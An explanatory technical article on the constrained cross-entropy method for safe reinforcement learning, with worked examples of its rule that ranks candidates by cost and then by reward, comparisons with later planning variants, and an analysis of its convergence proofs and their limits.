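# Constrained policy search by sampling: filtering candidate policies by a safety threshold and ranking the rest by reward

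## What policy search by sampling is and how a safety limit enters it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a number that measures harm or danger, and aims for a high reward while keeping the cost below a limit. One family of methods does this by sampling many candidate behaviours at random, trying each one, discarding those whose cost is too high, and sampling the next batch near the highest-reward candidates that remain. Wen and Topcu introduced the family's central algorithm in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

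### The constrained problem

A robot might have to reach a charging station without crossing an open stairwell. A policy is the rule that picks the robot's next action from its sensor readings. In most current work, the policy is a neural network whose parameters θ, a list of numbers, determine its behavior. Wen and Topcu tested their algorithm on a similar simulated robot, with a goal region, a bad region and sensors that covered only the robot's surroundings. Their network was small, with two hidden layers of 30 units each.

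One run of a policy from start to end is a rollout. Let a rollout last 1,000 steps, and let the robot earn a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the station and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in the stairwell. Adding these up over the rollout gives a total reward R and a total cost C. Wheels slip and starting positions vary, so the same policy produces a different R and C each time, and the usual yardstick is the average over rollouts, the expected value E. With a threshold d for the highest acceptable cost, the problem is:

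maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

A policy that meets the condition is feasible. With d = 1, the robot may spend at most one step per rollout in the stairwell on average.

The standard name for this set-up is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how likely each next state is, given only the present state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and the threshold. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a car that must reach a goal among obstacles, and adds the requirement that every policy the car runs during training be feasible, not just the final one. A search that must run an unsafe candidate to find out that it is unsafe violates this requirement, which matters much more on a real robot than in a simulator.

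### Limits on the average, on the probability and on every rollout

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost even if most of its rollouts contain a violation. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance of being in the stairwell at each of the 1,000 steps, independently of the other steps. The expected number of violations is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the policy is feasible at d = 1. The chance of a rollout with no violations is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of rollouts contain at least one.

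A second policy might avoid the stairwell in 99 rollouts out of 100 and spend 100 steps there in the other. Its expected cost is also 1. Which policy is better depends on whether the damage comes from entering the stairwell or from the time spent there, and the average does not show which.

Two stricter kinds of limit distinguish the policies. A chance constraint caps the probability that a rollout goes wrong, while an almost-sure constraint allows no rollout to go wrong.

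| Kind of limit | Condition in the example | Frequent slips (0.1% at each step) | Rare long visits (100 steps in 1% of rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average cost | E[C] ≤ 1 | met | met |
| On the probability of a bad rollout | P(C > 0) ≤ 5% | broken (63%) | met (1%) |
| On every rollout | C = 0 each time | broken | broken |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations of the safety constraint, some of which apply the limit at each step instead of to the whole rollout.

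*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how much a limit on every rollout can differ from a limit on the average. Each step left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage; going right ends both. If no rollout may do more than five units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If the limit is five units on average, the best policy in the example goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies earn five units of reward on average, but the second does more than five units of damage in about a third of its rollouts.

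Trained systems show the same gap. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, evaluated five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per rollout. The average cost of the worst tenth of rollouts was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average, so much of this excess is a failure to meet the constraint in the first place. One algorithm did stay within the budget on one task, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of rollouts still averaged 139.

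A tight enough average limit can stand in for a probability limit, because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to link the two formulations. In the stairwell example, setting d = 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of rollouts contain a violation. For the robot with independent slips, this is only slightly stricter than a 5% probability limit, since a 5% chance of a violation corresponds to an expected count of about 0.051. For the robot with rare long visits, it is far too strict, because the expected count of 1 is twenty times the threshold although only 1% of rollouts contain a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar implication and notes that the converse does not hold.

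Most work in the field constrains expected cost, largely because averages are easier to work with. Expected cost has the same additive form as expected reward, so the tools for one carry over to the other. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that expected cost is a linear function of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, and that when the transition probabilities are known, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. They add that a chance constraint depends on the distribution of whole rollouts, and that the set of policies satisfying it is in general not convex, so a mixture of two acceptable policies may be unacceptable.

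A limit on expected cost can also serve as a limit on the probability of a bad rollout, which matters for methods that sample. If a rollout costs 1 when the robot enters the stairwell at any point and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a bad rollout. Wen and Topcu define cost over the whole rollout partly for this reason. In one of their experiments, the cost is −1 if the robot reaches the goal and never enters the bad region, and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of −0.5 means the robot must succeed in at least half of all rollouts. A paper that limits "expected cost" may therefore be limiting a probability, depending on how it defines the cost.

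### Searching without gradients

Most reinforcement learning improves a single policy step by step. It estimates the gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the reward rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little that way. Policy search by sampling uses no gradient and treats the policy as a black box, observing only the score for each set of parameters. The simplest version draws parameters at random from a fixed distribution and keeps the best set. *Low-complexity modular policies*, which applies the cross-entropy method to Pac-Man, explains that this method also guesses at random but improves the distribution it draws from every round.

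A round has four steps.

1. Draw N candidates, each a full set of parameters, from the sampling distribution. This is often a Gaussian with some mean and covariance.
2. Run each candidate for a number of rollouts and average the rewards. The average is its score.
3. Rank the candidates by score and keep the best share ρ, the elite fraction, which is typically between 1% and 10%. The candidates in this top share are the elites.
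4. Refit the sampling distribution to the elites. For a Gaussian, the new mean is the mean of the elites and the new covariance is their covariance. Go back to step 1.

*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) demonstrates the rounds on a deliberately easy puzzle. A black box contains a hidden string of ten zeros and ones and returns the number of matching positions for any guess. The search starts with even odds for every position, draws 50 guesses a round and sets ρ to 0.1. After the first round, the cut-off for the elites was 7 matches, and every elite had a 1 in the fifth position, so the refit set the probability of a 1 there to 100%. The cut-off rose to 9 in the second round and 10 in the third, by which time the distribution produced the hidden string every time.

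The name comes from the fourth step, refitting, which chooses the distribution in the allowed family that makes the elites most likely. This is the same as minimising a measure of mismatch called cross-entropy. Reuven Rubinstein developed the idea in the 1990s to estimate the probability of very rare events, such as failures in communication networks. Nearly all runs of a plain simulation produce ordinary outcomes, so Rubinstein's procedure shifts the simulation towards the rare event round by round. In one of the tutorial's examples, where the event had a probability of about 1.3 in 100,000, the adaptive procedure took about three seconds of computing, while plain simulation took about 6,350 seconds to reach the same accuracy. The procedure extends easily to optimisation because a very good policy is also a rare event under random guessing.

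In 2003 Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat brought the method to reinforcement learning in *The Cross Entropy method for Fast Policy Search*. They also described its best-known weakness. The elites resemble one another, so the distribution narrows with each refit, and if it narrows too early the search gets stuck on a mediocre answer. Their partial remedy was to move only part of the way to the refitted distribution each time, 70% in their experiments. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that without a safeguard, the spread shrank to nothing around a suboptimal policy in a small problem with 500 candidates and 50 elites per round. Adding a constant amount of random noise at every refit let the search reach the optimum from all three starting points.

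The method is still in everyday use two decades later. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan robot movements, with sequences of actions as candidates instead of policies. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) adapts it to training language models that act as agents. Its analysis shows a bias that matters for safety. Keeping the top share by rank is mildly risk-seeking, because a behaviour with erratic results lands in the top share more often than a steady one with the same average. The paper ranks single rollouts. Averaging several rollouts per candidate, as in step 2 above, weakens the bias but does not remove it.

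### Costs that have no useful gradient

The cross-entropy method needs only one score per candidate, however that score is computed. The policy may be a list of if-then rules, as in the Pac-Man work, and the score may jump from one value to another. The score may also depend on the whole history of a rollout. Wen and Topcu give the example of the expected minimum distance to any obstacle, and they use a quantity of this kind in one of their objectives. Finding the minimum distance for a rollout requires checking every step. Work on language models has turned to gradient-free search for a similar reason. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a model on how well its answer to a question agrees with a separate answer about whether it knows, and ordinary backpropagation provides no gradient across the two answers.

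Gradient methods can still handle such costs in some cases. Mestres and colleagues derive a gradient formula for any bounded cost defined on a whole rollout, even one with jumps, provided that the policy chooses its actions at random with probabilities that vary smoothly with its parameters. In practice, a cost that records only whether the rollout stayed safe tended to stall learning, possibly because it carries so little information, so they trained with a smoothed cost per step instead. Sampling has a milder form of the same problem. If every candidate in a round enters the stairwell in every rollout, they all have the same cost, so ranking them by cost is arbitrary.

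Sampling also uses many rollouts. A search with 100 candidates, 20 rollouts each and 50 rounds takes 100,000. Wen and Topcu expect their algorithm to need more data than gradient methods, especially in large systems, because it infers nothing about policies it has not tried. But they note that the candidates are independent and can run in parallel. It is less clear than it once seemed how badly the approach scales with the number of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results from a related gradient-free method on language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 candidates per round, though those results are for reward alone, without a safety limit.

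### Why a limit is not one more reward term

The obvious way to make any of these methods safe is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Mannor and colleagues did this in a maze experiment, where trying to walk into a wall incurred a high cost that lowered the score. In general, the score becomes E[R] − w·E[C], where the weight w sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth.

Suppose the robot can take a direct route past the stairwell, with an expected reward of 600 and an expected cost of 3, or a detour with an expected reward of 500 and an expected cost of 0.5. The threshold is 1, so only the detour is feasible. If the search instead ranks policies by reward minus w times cost, then with w = 20 the direct route scores 540 and the detour 490, so the search picks the unsafe direct route. The detour scores higher once w exceeds 40, but above w = 1,000 a robot that never moves, with no reward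 and no cost, scores higher than both. The right range for w depends on the candidates' rewards, which are unknown before the search, and it shifts if the designer doubles the reward per step. The threshold doesn't change with the rewards, and it is easy to interpret because it is measured in steps in the stairwell per rollout.

Mestres and colleagues ran into this difficulty on real tasks. When they trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height, a standard algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method, provided the penalty had the right weight. But that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. In a drone task, raising the penalties made training unstable, though they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

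Wen and Topcu start from the observation that a policy whose reward is only locally the best, meaning that no small change improves it, is usually good enough, while a policy that slightly exceeds a safety limit may not be acceptable at all. A weighted sum of reward and cost can't capture this difference, because it will accept slightly more cost for slightly more reward at any level of cost, including at the limit. The argument is strongest where crossing the threshold has a definite consequence, such as a battery running flat. It is weaker for the limit of one step in the stairwell on average, which is closer to a convention, since an average of 1.05 is hardly worse than 0.95.

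Several kinds of method handle the asymmetry better than a fixed penalty does. Lagrangian methods keep the weighted sum but adjust the weight during training, and shields block individual unsafe actions before the robot takes them. Sampling is more direct, because the cross-entropy method can measure each candidate's cost and reward before ranking and need not combine them into a single score. The constrained cross-entropy method ranks by cost until enough candidates are feasible, and then ranks the feasible ones by reward.

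## The selection rule: safety first, then reward

The constrained cross-entropy method differs from the ordinary cross-entropy method mainly in how it selects elites. Wen and Topcu designed it for searches that start with infeasible policies or have not yet found a feasible one.

### One iteration, step by step

The designer chooses the threshold d, the elite fraction ρ, the number of candidates n and a starting distribution. Wen and Topcu write G for a policy's expected reward and H for its expected cost.

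1. Draw n policies from the sampling distribution.
2. Run each policy for a number of rollouts and average the results to estimate its G and H.
3. Sort the candidates by H, lowest first. Let k = ⌈ρn⌉, which is ρn rounded up to a whole number. The first k candidates are the provisional elites.
4. Check the candidate at rank k. If its cost is above d, the provisional elites stand.
5. If its cost is at or below d, at least k candidates are feasible. Drop all infeasible candidates, sort the rest by G, highest first, and make the first k of these the elites instead.
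6. Refit the sampling distribution to the elites, with more weight on those with higher rewards, and return to step 1.

The check in step 4 happens in every iteration, so the search goes back to ranking by cost if a later batch contains too few feasible candidates. The change from one ranking to the other is gradual. When exactly k candidates are feasible, both rankings select those k. Reward starts to affect selection when k + 1 candidates are feasible, because one of them must then be dropped.

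### Two worked iterations

In this example, n = 10, ρ = 0.3 and d = 5, so k = 3. The table lists two batches in order of cost.

| Rank by cost | First batch: cost | Reward | Elite | Second batch: cost | Reward | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 3 | yes | 2.0 | 3 | |
| 2 | 5.5 | 9 | yes | 3.1 | 5 | |
| 3 | 6.0 | 7 | yes | 4.2 | 8 | yes |
| 4 | 7.2 | 10 | | 4.6 | 6 | yes |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8 | | 4.9 | 9 | yes |
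| 6 | 9.0 | 12 | | 5.2 | 12 | |
| 7 | 9.5 | 4 | | 6.1 | 10 | |
| 8 | 11 | 11 | | 6.5 | 7 | |
| 9 | 12 | 6 | | 7.0 | 11 | |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | | 8.3 | 9 | |

In the first batch, the candidate at rank 3 has a cost of 6.0, which is above the threshold. The three candidates with the lowest costs therefore become the elites, although two of them are infeasible. The ordinary cross-entropy method would have picked the candidates with rewards 13, 12 and 11, whose costs are 14, 9 and 11.

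Suppose the refitted distribution produces the second batch. The candidate at rank 3 now has a cost of 4.2, so the rule ranks the five feasible candidates by reward, and those with rewards of 9, 8 and 6 become the elites. The candidate with a reward of 12, the highest in the batch, is excluded because its cost exceeds the threshold, though only by 0.2.

The two safest candidates, with costs of 2.0 and 3.1, drop out too, because once candidates are ranked by reward, being far below the threshold doesn't improve their rank. The new elites have costs between 4.2 and 4.9, and a batch drawn around them may well include many candidates above 5. If fewer than three are feasible, the next iteration ranks by cost again. Where higher rewards tend to come with higher costs, as they do here, the selection rule pushes the search towards the threshold and keeps it there.

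### The reward-weighted update

Suppose each policy has a single parameter θ, and the elites with rewards 9, 8 and 6 have θ = 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Each elite counts in proportion to its reward, so the new mean of the sampling distribution is:

(9 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.2) / (9 + 8 + 6) = 14.2 / 23 ≈ 0.617

A plain average of the three would be 1.7 / 3 ≈ 0.567. The weights move the mean towards the elite with the highest reward. For a Gaussian, the same weights give an average θ² of about 0.489. Subtracting the square of the weighted mean gives a new variance of about 0.108, or a standard deviation of 0.33.

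This is a full step. Wen and Topcu move only part of the way, by a step size α between 0 and 1:

new mean = α × (weighted mean of elites) + (1 − α) × (old mean)

With α = 0.5 and an old mean of 0.3, the new mean would be about 0.459. The complete formula also replaces a share λ of the old mean with the average over all n candidates in the batch. It covers the natural exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and in which a few averages determine the whole distribution. For a Gaussian, these are the averages of θ and of its square.

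While the search is still ranking by cost, cost alone decides which candidates become elites, but the refit still weights them by reward, so reward affects where the next batch lies. In the first batch, the elites have rewards 3, 9 and 7. The only feasible one has the lowest reward and gets 3/19 of the weight, about 16%, while the infeasible candidate with a cost of 5.5 gets 47%. An unweighted refit would avoid this.

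### The objective behind the rule

Wen and Topcu derive the steps from a surrogate objective, a function of the sampling distribution that stands in for the original problem and is defined using quantiles. They define the ρ-quantile of a random quantity X as a number γ for which P(X ≤ γ) ≥ ρ and P(X ≥ γ) ≥ 1 − ρ. In the first batch, the 0.3-quantile of cost is 6.0, the third-lowest cost among the ten candidates. With so few candidates, every number from 6.0 to 7.2 fits the definition, and the algorithm uses the lowest. Checking the candidate at rank k therefore estimates whether the ρ-quantile of cost is at or below d. The ordinary method has a matching step for reward, in which, according to de Vries and colleagues, the score at rank ⌈ρn⌉ from the top estimates the (1 − ρ)-quantile of the scores.

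Now let U equal G for a feasible policy and 0 for an infeasible one. The surrogate objective is:

L(v) = E[G · 1{H ≤ q_H}] if q_H > d

L(v) = E[U · 1{U ≥ q_U}] if q_H ≤ d

v stands for the parameters of the sampling distribution, and the average E is over policies drawn from it. 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if not. The cut-off q_H is the ρ-quantile of cost, and q_U is the (1 − ρ)-quantile of U. Both lines add up the rewards of the elites and count every other policy as zero. The first batch gives an estimate of (3 + 9 + 7)/10 = 1.9, and the second gives (9 + 8 + 6)/10 = 2.3.

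Wen and Topcu show that once a share ρ of the policies is feasible, L lies between two simpler quantities. The upper one is the value the ordinary method would get by ignoring cost, which is (12 + 11 + 10)/10 = 3.3 in the second batch. The lower one is the value the lowest-cost candidates would give, which is (3 + 5 + 8)/10 = 1.6. The gap between 3.3 and 2.3 is the reward lost by applying the threshold in this batch.

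However, L can be misleading as a statement of the goal, because the distribution with the highest L may be unsafe. Suppose nearly every sampled policy were like the most dangerous candidate of the first batch, with a cost of 14 and a reward of 13. Then q_H would be about 14, the first line would apply, and L would be about 0.3 × 13 = 3.9. A distribution concentrated on the best feasible candidate of the second batch, with a reward of 9, would have an L of only about 2.7.

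The algorithm avoids this by holding the cut-offs at their values under the current distribution during each update. With the cut-off fixed at 6.0, policies with a cost of 14 contribute nothing to the objective, and drawing more policies with costs of 6.0 or less raises it. The algorithm then uses the next batch to set a new cut-off, which is usually lower. Wen and Topcu describe the update as approximately following the gradient of log L with the cut-offs fixed, and their convergence proof concerns this process.

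### Why the reward must be positive

U is 0 for every infeasible policy, so feasible policies rank first only if their rewards are above 0. If the reward were the negative of the energy used, a feasible policy with a reward of −2 would rank below every infeasible one.

Negative rewards can also push the weighted mean outside the range of the elites. For example, two elites with rewards 2 and −1 and parameters 1.0 and 0.5 have a weighted mean of (2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5)/(2 − 1) = 1.5, which lies beyond the better elite. If the rewards summed to 0, the mean would be undefined. Wen and Topcu therefore assume a positive lower bound on G, and in experiments where the reward J of a rollout was not always positive, they used exp(J) instead.

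The exponential is always positive and preserves the ranking of single rollouts, but it can change the ranking of policies. A policy that always earns 2 has a higher average reward than one that earns 0 or 3 with equal chance. After exponentiation, the first scores e² ≈ 7.4 and the second (1 + e³)/2 ≈ 10.5, so the second ranks higher. Wen and Topcu's simulated robot moved deterministically, which made this effect less likely than it would be in a noisy environment.

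The exponential also shifts weight toward the best elite. If the rewards 9, 8 and 6 in the example became e⁹, e⁸ and e⁶, the best elite would carry 71% of the weight instead of 39%, and the new mean would be 0.842. Adding a constant is another way to make rewards positive. It does not change which policies are chosen as elites, because it preserves the order of the average rewards, but it does change the refit. Adding 100 to each reward would make the weights nearly equal and give a mean of 0.570.

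### The threshold judges a policy, the elite fraction a batch

A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the limit d. The elite fraction ρ is a share of the sampled policies, and it sets how many of them must be feasible before reward affects the ranking. Setting ρ = 0.3 does not mean that policies behave safely 30% of the time, nor does ρ = 0.95 produce policies that are 95% safe. For example, the robot that enters the stairwell in 63% of its rollouts is feasible at d = 1 whatever the value of ρ.

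Raising ρ does not make the selection stricter, as the second batch shows. With ρ = 0.5, five candidates must be feasible. Exactly five are, so all of them become elites regardless of reward. With ρ = 0.6, the candidate at rank 6 has a cost of 5.2, so the search selects the six candidates with the lowest costs. They include the infeasible candidate with a reward of 12, which the rule rejected at ρ = 0.3. That candidate gets the largest weight in the refit, 12/43 or about 28%.

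A very low ρ can also leave too few elites to refit the Gaussian. With ρ = 0.1 there is only one, and a full refit to a single point leaves no spread. In Wen and Topcu's version, ρ sets both the number of elites and when the switch happens, so a designer cannot change one without changing the other.

To limit the probability of an accident, a designer has to use the cost and the threshold, assigning a cost of 1 to each rollout that contains an accident. The elite fraction can stay at 0.3.

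### Earlier planners that only discarded

Robot path planners used a simpler filter before 2018. Kobilarov (2011), in *Cross-Entropy Randomized Motion Planning*, applied the cross-entropy method to a distribution over feasible paths. The largest example was a simulated helicopter flying over three-dimensional terrain. Kobilarov (2012), in *KISS Post-doctoral Fellowship Final Report*, describes the procedure for small satellites manoeuvring near other spacecraft. It first finds the best trajectory without considering obstacles and centres a wide distribution on it. It then samples trajectories and refits the distribution using only those that violate no constraint. In a simulated flight around a larger spacecraft, the search took 11 iterations with 1,000 samples and about 30 seconds of computing.

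Livingston, Wolff and Murray (2015), in *Cross-entropy Temporal Logic Motion Planning*, replaced the collision check with a check against a formula in linear temporal logic. This formal language expresses requirements on the order of events, such as visiting one region before another while always avoiding a third. Wen and Topcu say that both methods simply discard trajectories that violate the constraint, and treat these methods as a special case of their own in which the constraint is either satisfied or violated. This is not quite fair to Livingston and colleagues, who also proposed reusing the parts of a trajectory that satisfy some of the formula.

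The special case also fits only when at least k trajectories are valid. Suppose each valid trajectory has a cost of 0 and each violating one a cost of 1. When fewer than k are valid, Wen and Topcu's rule fills the remaining elite places with violating trajectories, chosen arbitrarily because their costs are equal. Kobilarov's planner, by contrast, never refits to a violating trajectory.

However, a filter that only discards cannot use candidates that narrowly miss the safety threshold. In the first batch of the example, it would keep one candidate out of ten, and in a batch with no feasible candidates, it would have nothing to refit to. Ranking by a graded cost still shows which infeasible candidates come closest to the limit. Kobilarov reports a similar weakness, in that the search will probably miss the best trajectory if it runs through a narrow passage that the search is very unlikely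 to sample. For such cases, he combined the method with standard motion planning.

### When to switch from cost to reward

Later work uses the rule mostly for planning, where each candidate is a sequence of actions and a learned model predicts its reward and cost. Three versions, all building on Wen and Topcu, differ in when they switch to ranking by reward. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) switches as soon as one candidate is feasible. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) switches once there are enough feasible candidates to fill the elite set. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) switches once there are as many safe candidates as a number the designer sets separately.

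| Version | Ranks by reward when | Elites before that | Elites after that | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Topcu | at least k = ⌈ρn⌉ are feasible | the k cheapest | the k best feasible | weighted by reward |
| Liu and colleagues | at least one is feasible | the k cheapest | up to k feasible | unweighted |
| Ma and colleagues | at least as many are feasible as there are elite places | the cheapest, filling every place | the best feasible, filling every place | unweighted |
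| Huang and colleagues | a set number are safe | the k cheapest | up to k safe | unweighted |

Wen and Topcu's switching test is equivalent to that of Ma and colleagues, because the candidate at rank k is feasible exactly when at least k candidates are. Ma and colleagues use 50 elites out of 500 candidates, or 100 out of 1,000 when the input is images, so reward affects selection once 10% of the candidates are feasible. The second phase therefore starts with a full set of feasible elites and some spread left in the distribution. The drawback is that infeasible candidates shape the distribution until then.

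Liu and colleagues say their method differs from Wen and Topcu's in using a worst-case cost instead of an average and in optimising actions instead of policy parameters. A third difference, which they don't list, is that their method switches earlier from ranking by cost to ranking by reward. With their settings of 500 candidates and 12 elites, this matters only in iterations with 1 to 11 feasible candidates, when the elite set consists of just those candidates.

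In the first batch of the worked example, that would be the single candidate with a cost of 4.8 and a reward of 3. The refitted distribution would be centered on that candidate with zero variance. Liu and colleagues end the search when the elites' variances sum to less than 0.01, so the planner would stop and return this candidate. The second phase would end before reward had any effect, even if much better feasible candidates were nearby.

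Liu and colleagues have a good reason for keeping infeasible candidates out, though. Close to a hazard, most sampled action sequences may be unsafe. If unsafe sequences fill most of the elite places, they pull the mean towards themselves, and the next batch contains even more of them. Liu and colleagues make this argument against searches that subtract a penalty from the reward, but part of it also applies to Wen and Topcu's first phase. In the first batch, the two infeasible elites carry 84% of the weight. Ranking by cost limits the damage, because these elites are the least unsafe of the infeasible candidates and the cut-off usually falls from one iteration to the next.

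The early switch is better suited to planning and the later one to policy search. A planner that executes one action and then plans again loses little if one search ends early with a safe but mediocre plan. A search for policy parameters runs once, so if its distribution collapses onto the first feasible candidate, it cannot recover unless the designer restarts it or adds noise.

Huang and colleagues make the choice adjustable by setting the number of safe candidates required to start the second phase separately from the number of elites, k. If the required number is smaller than k, the second phase can begin with an incomplete elite set, as in Liu and colleagues' method. If it is larger, the second phase begins later, but reward determines which safe candidates become elites from its first iteration. In the example, the second batch contains five safe candidates. If six were required, the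 elites would be the three candidates with the lowest constraint cost, and their average reward would be 5.3 instead of 7.7.

With several constraints, the search must either count a candidate as feasible only if it meets all of them or apply them in some order. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses Wen and Topcu's switch, which it makes only once the candidate at the last elite rank violates no constraints. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) apply the constraints in order of priority, moving to the next as long as at least one candidate passes.

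### What the search returns

The versions also differ in what they return, which affects how useful the threshold test is. Liu and colleagues return the elite with the highest reward, a candidate whose predicted cost the planner has checked. Ma and colleagues return the mean of the final distribution, and Huang and colleagues return a new sample from it. Wen and Topcu return the distribution itself and report its average reward and cost.

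The mean of feasible candidates may not be feasible. If half the elites pass the stairwell on the left and half on the right, the average of their action sequences may lead into it. This is less of a problem once the distribution has narrowed around one route. Kobilarov used a mixture of Gaussians to represent several groups of good trajectories, which can keep a cluster on each side. He found, though, that a single Gaussian was often enough with sufficient samples. With a single Gaussian, it is safer to evaluate the mean as one more candidate before using it.

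## What has been proved about the rule and what the first experiments found

Wen and Topcu proved that their search converges under certain conditions. They did not prove that it converges to a feasible policy, although it found feasible policies in all their robot experiments.

### The update as a gradient step

The convergence argument starts from the refit, which moves the distribution's averages a fraction α of the way towards those of the reward-weighted elites. Wen and Topcu show that, as long as the cut-offs stay fixed, the gap between the two sets of averages is the gradient of log L, where L is the surrogate objective. The algorithm therefore performs gradient ascent in the space of sampling distributions.

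The step approximates a natural gradient step on the distribution's parameters. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the parameters. For example, moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1 changes the distribution a lot if its standard deviation is 0.05, but hardly at all if it is 5.

With infinitely many candidates and ever smaller steps, the averages would follow a smooth path given by a differential equation:

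dη/dt = (average over the reward-weighted elites) − η

η stands for the distribution's averages and t for time. At an equilibrium the right-hand side is zero, so the weighted elites have the same averages as the whole distribution, and refitting the distribution to them does not change it.

### What the proof assumes

The actual search deviates from this path because it uses finite batches and steps of finite size. Several of the premises ensure that these errors eventually vanish.

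- The number of candidates grows with the iteration number l, at least in proportion to some positive power of l.
- The step sizes α shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite, as with 1/l. If they shrank faster, the search might stop before it arrived anywhere.
- The share λ of the batch average that the refit mixes in also shrinks, and it must shrink faster if the batches grow slowly.
- The ρ-quantile of cost and the (1 − ρ)-quantile of U (the reward, set to 0 for infeasible policies) are single numbers for every distribution in the family.
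- Reward and cost are bounded, and reward stays above some positive number.
- The policy parameters and the distribution parameters each lie in a closed and bounded set, and the search never reaches the edge of the second one. Every distribution has some spread in every direction.
- The differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point.

Wen's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (2019), contains the full proofs. Wen first shows that the quantiles of a batch approach the true quantiles. The chance of an error of any given size falls exponentially with the number of candidates, so such errors eventually stop as the batches grow. Wen then shows that the noise from the mixing term does not build up, and applies a general theorem about noisy step-by-step procedures. The argument follows *A stochastic approximation framework for a class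 of randomized optimization algorithms* (2012), which treats a class of random-sampling optimisers this way.

The proof assumes that reward and cost are bounded, which is easy to satisfy. It also assumes that batches grow, which is feasible with enough computation, but Wen's test on a simple control problem drew 100 candidates in every iteration. Finally, it assumes that each candidate's reward and cost are known exactly, whereas the algorithm estimates them from a few rollouts.

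The assumption that the quantiles are unique is stranger, because it fails exactly where the search switches from ranking by cost to ranking by reward. If exactly a share ρ of the policies is feasible, then U is 0 for the infeasible policies and at least some positive amount for the feasible ones, so any number in the gap fits the definition of the (1 − ρ)-quantile. A search that moves smoothly from too few feasible policies to enough of them must pass through such a distribution. This is probably a flaw in the write-up more than in the algorithm, since both rankings select the same elites at that point.

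### The three theorems

The sampling distribution converges with probability 1 to a connected internally chain recurrent set of the differential equation (Theorem 4.1). Roughly, a path that starts at any point of such a set can return to that point, with a few arbitrarily small nudges if necessary. A single equilibrium is such a set, but so is a closed loop, so Theorem 4.1 alone does not rule out the search circling forever.

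Theorem 4.2 applies when the update direction is the gradient of a function φ of the distribution. An equilibrium that is an isolated local maximum of φ is then stable, meaning that every path that comes close enough to it converges to it. If, in addition, all equilibria are isolated, the search converges to one of them with probability 1 (Theorem 4.3).

The proofs of both theorems rely on φ increasing along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium, which rules out loops. But Wen and Topcu do not show that φ exists. It always exists when the distribution has one parameter, but with several parameters, a field of directions may not be the gradient of any function. Log L cannot generally serve as φ because the cut-offs shift as the distribution changes. The result that rules out loops therefore depends on φ existing, which nobody has checked for a neural-network policy in these experiments.

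All three theorems describe the limit of infinitely many iterations. They give no convergence rate, so a designer cannot use them to judge how good the distribution is after 100 iterations. Wen and Topcu also acknowledge that the limit may be only a local optimum, a limitation shared by the ordinary cross-entropy method. *Online variants of the cross-entropy method* (2008) restates a result of Costa and colleagues for searches over strings of zeros and ones. Such a search always settles on a single string, and the chance that it ever samples the best string approaches 1 only as the step size becomes small.

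### How the search can settle on an infeasible policy

None of the theorems guarantees a feasible limit, and a small example shows that the limit can be infeasible. Suppose the policy has one parameter θ, the threshold is 5, and the cost has two valleys:

| θ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The cost is linear between these points. The lowest cost in the left valley is 6, which is above the threshold, and only values of θ from 7 to 13 are feasible. Every policy earns the same reward, ρ is 0.2, and candidates come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation fixed at 1.

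The nearest feasible policy is seven standard deviations from the mean, so the chance of drawing one is about 1 in 800 billion. The lowest-cost fifth of the candidates lies between about −0.25 and 0.25, with a mean within a millionth of 0, so refitting changes practically nothing. If the mean starts at 1 instead, the elites still cluster around 0, and refitting moves the mean back toward them. The search is therefore at a stable equilibrium where almost every policy it draws is infeasible.

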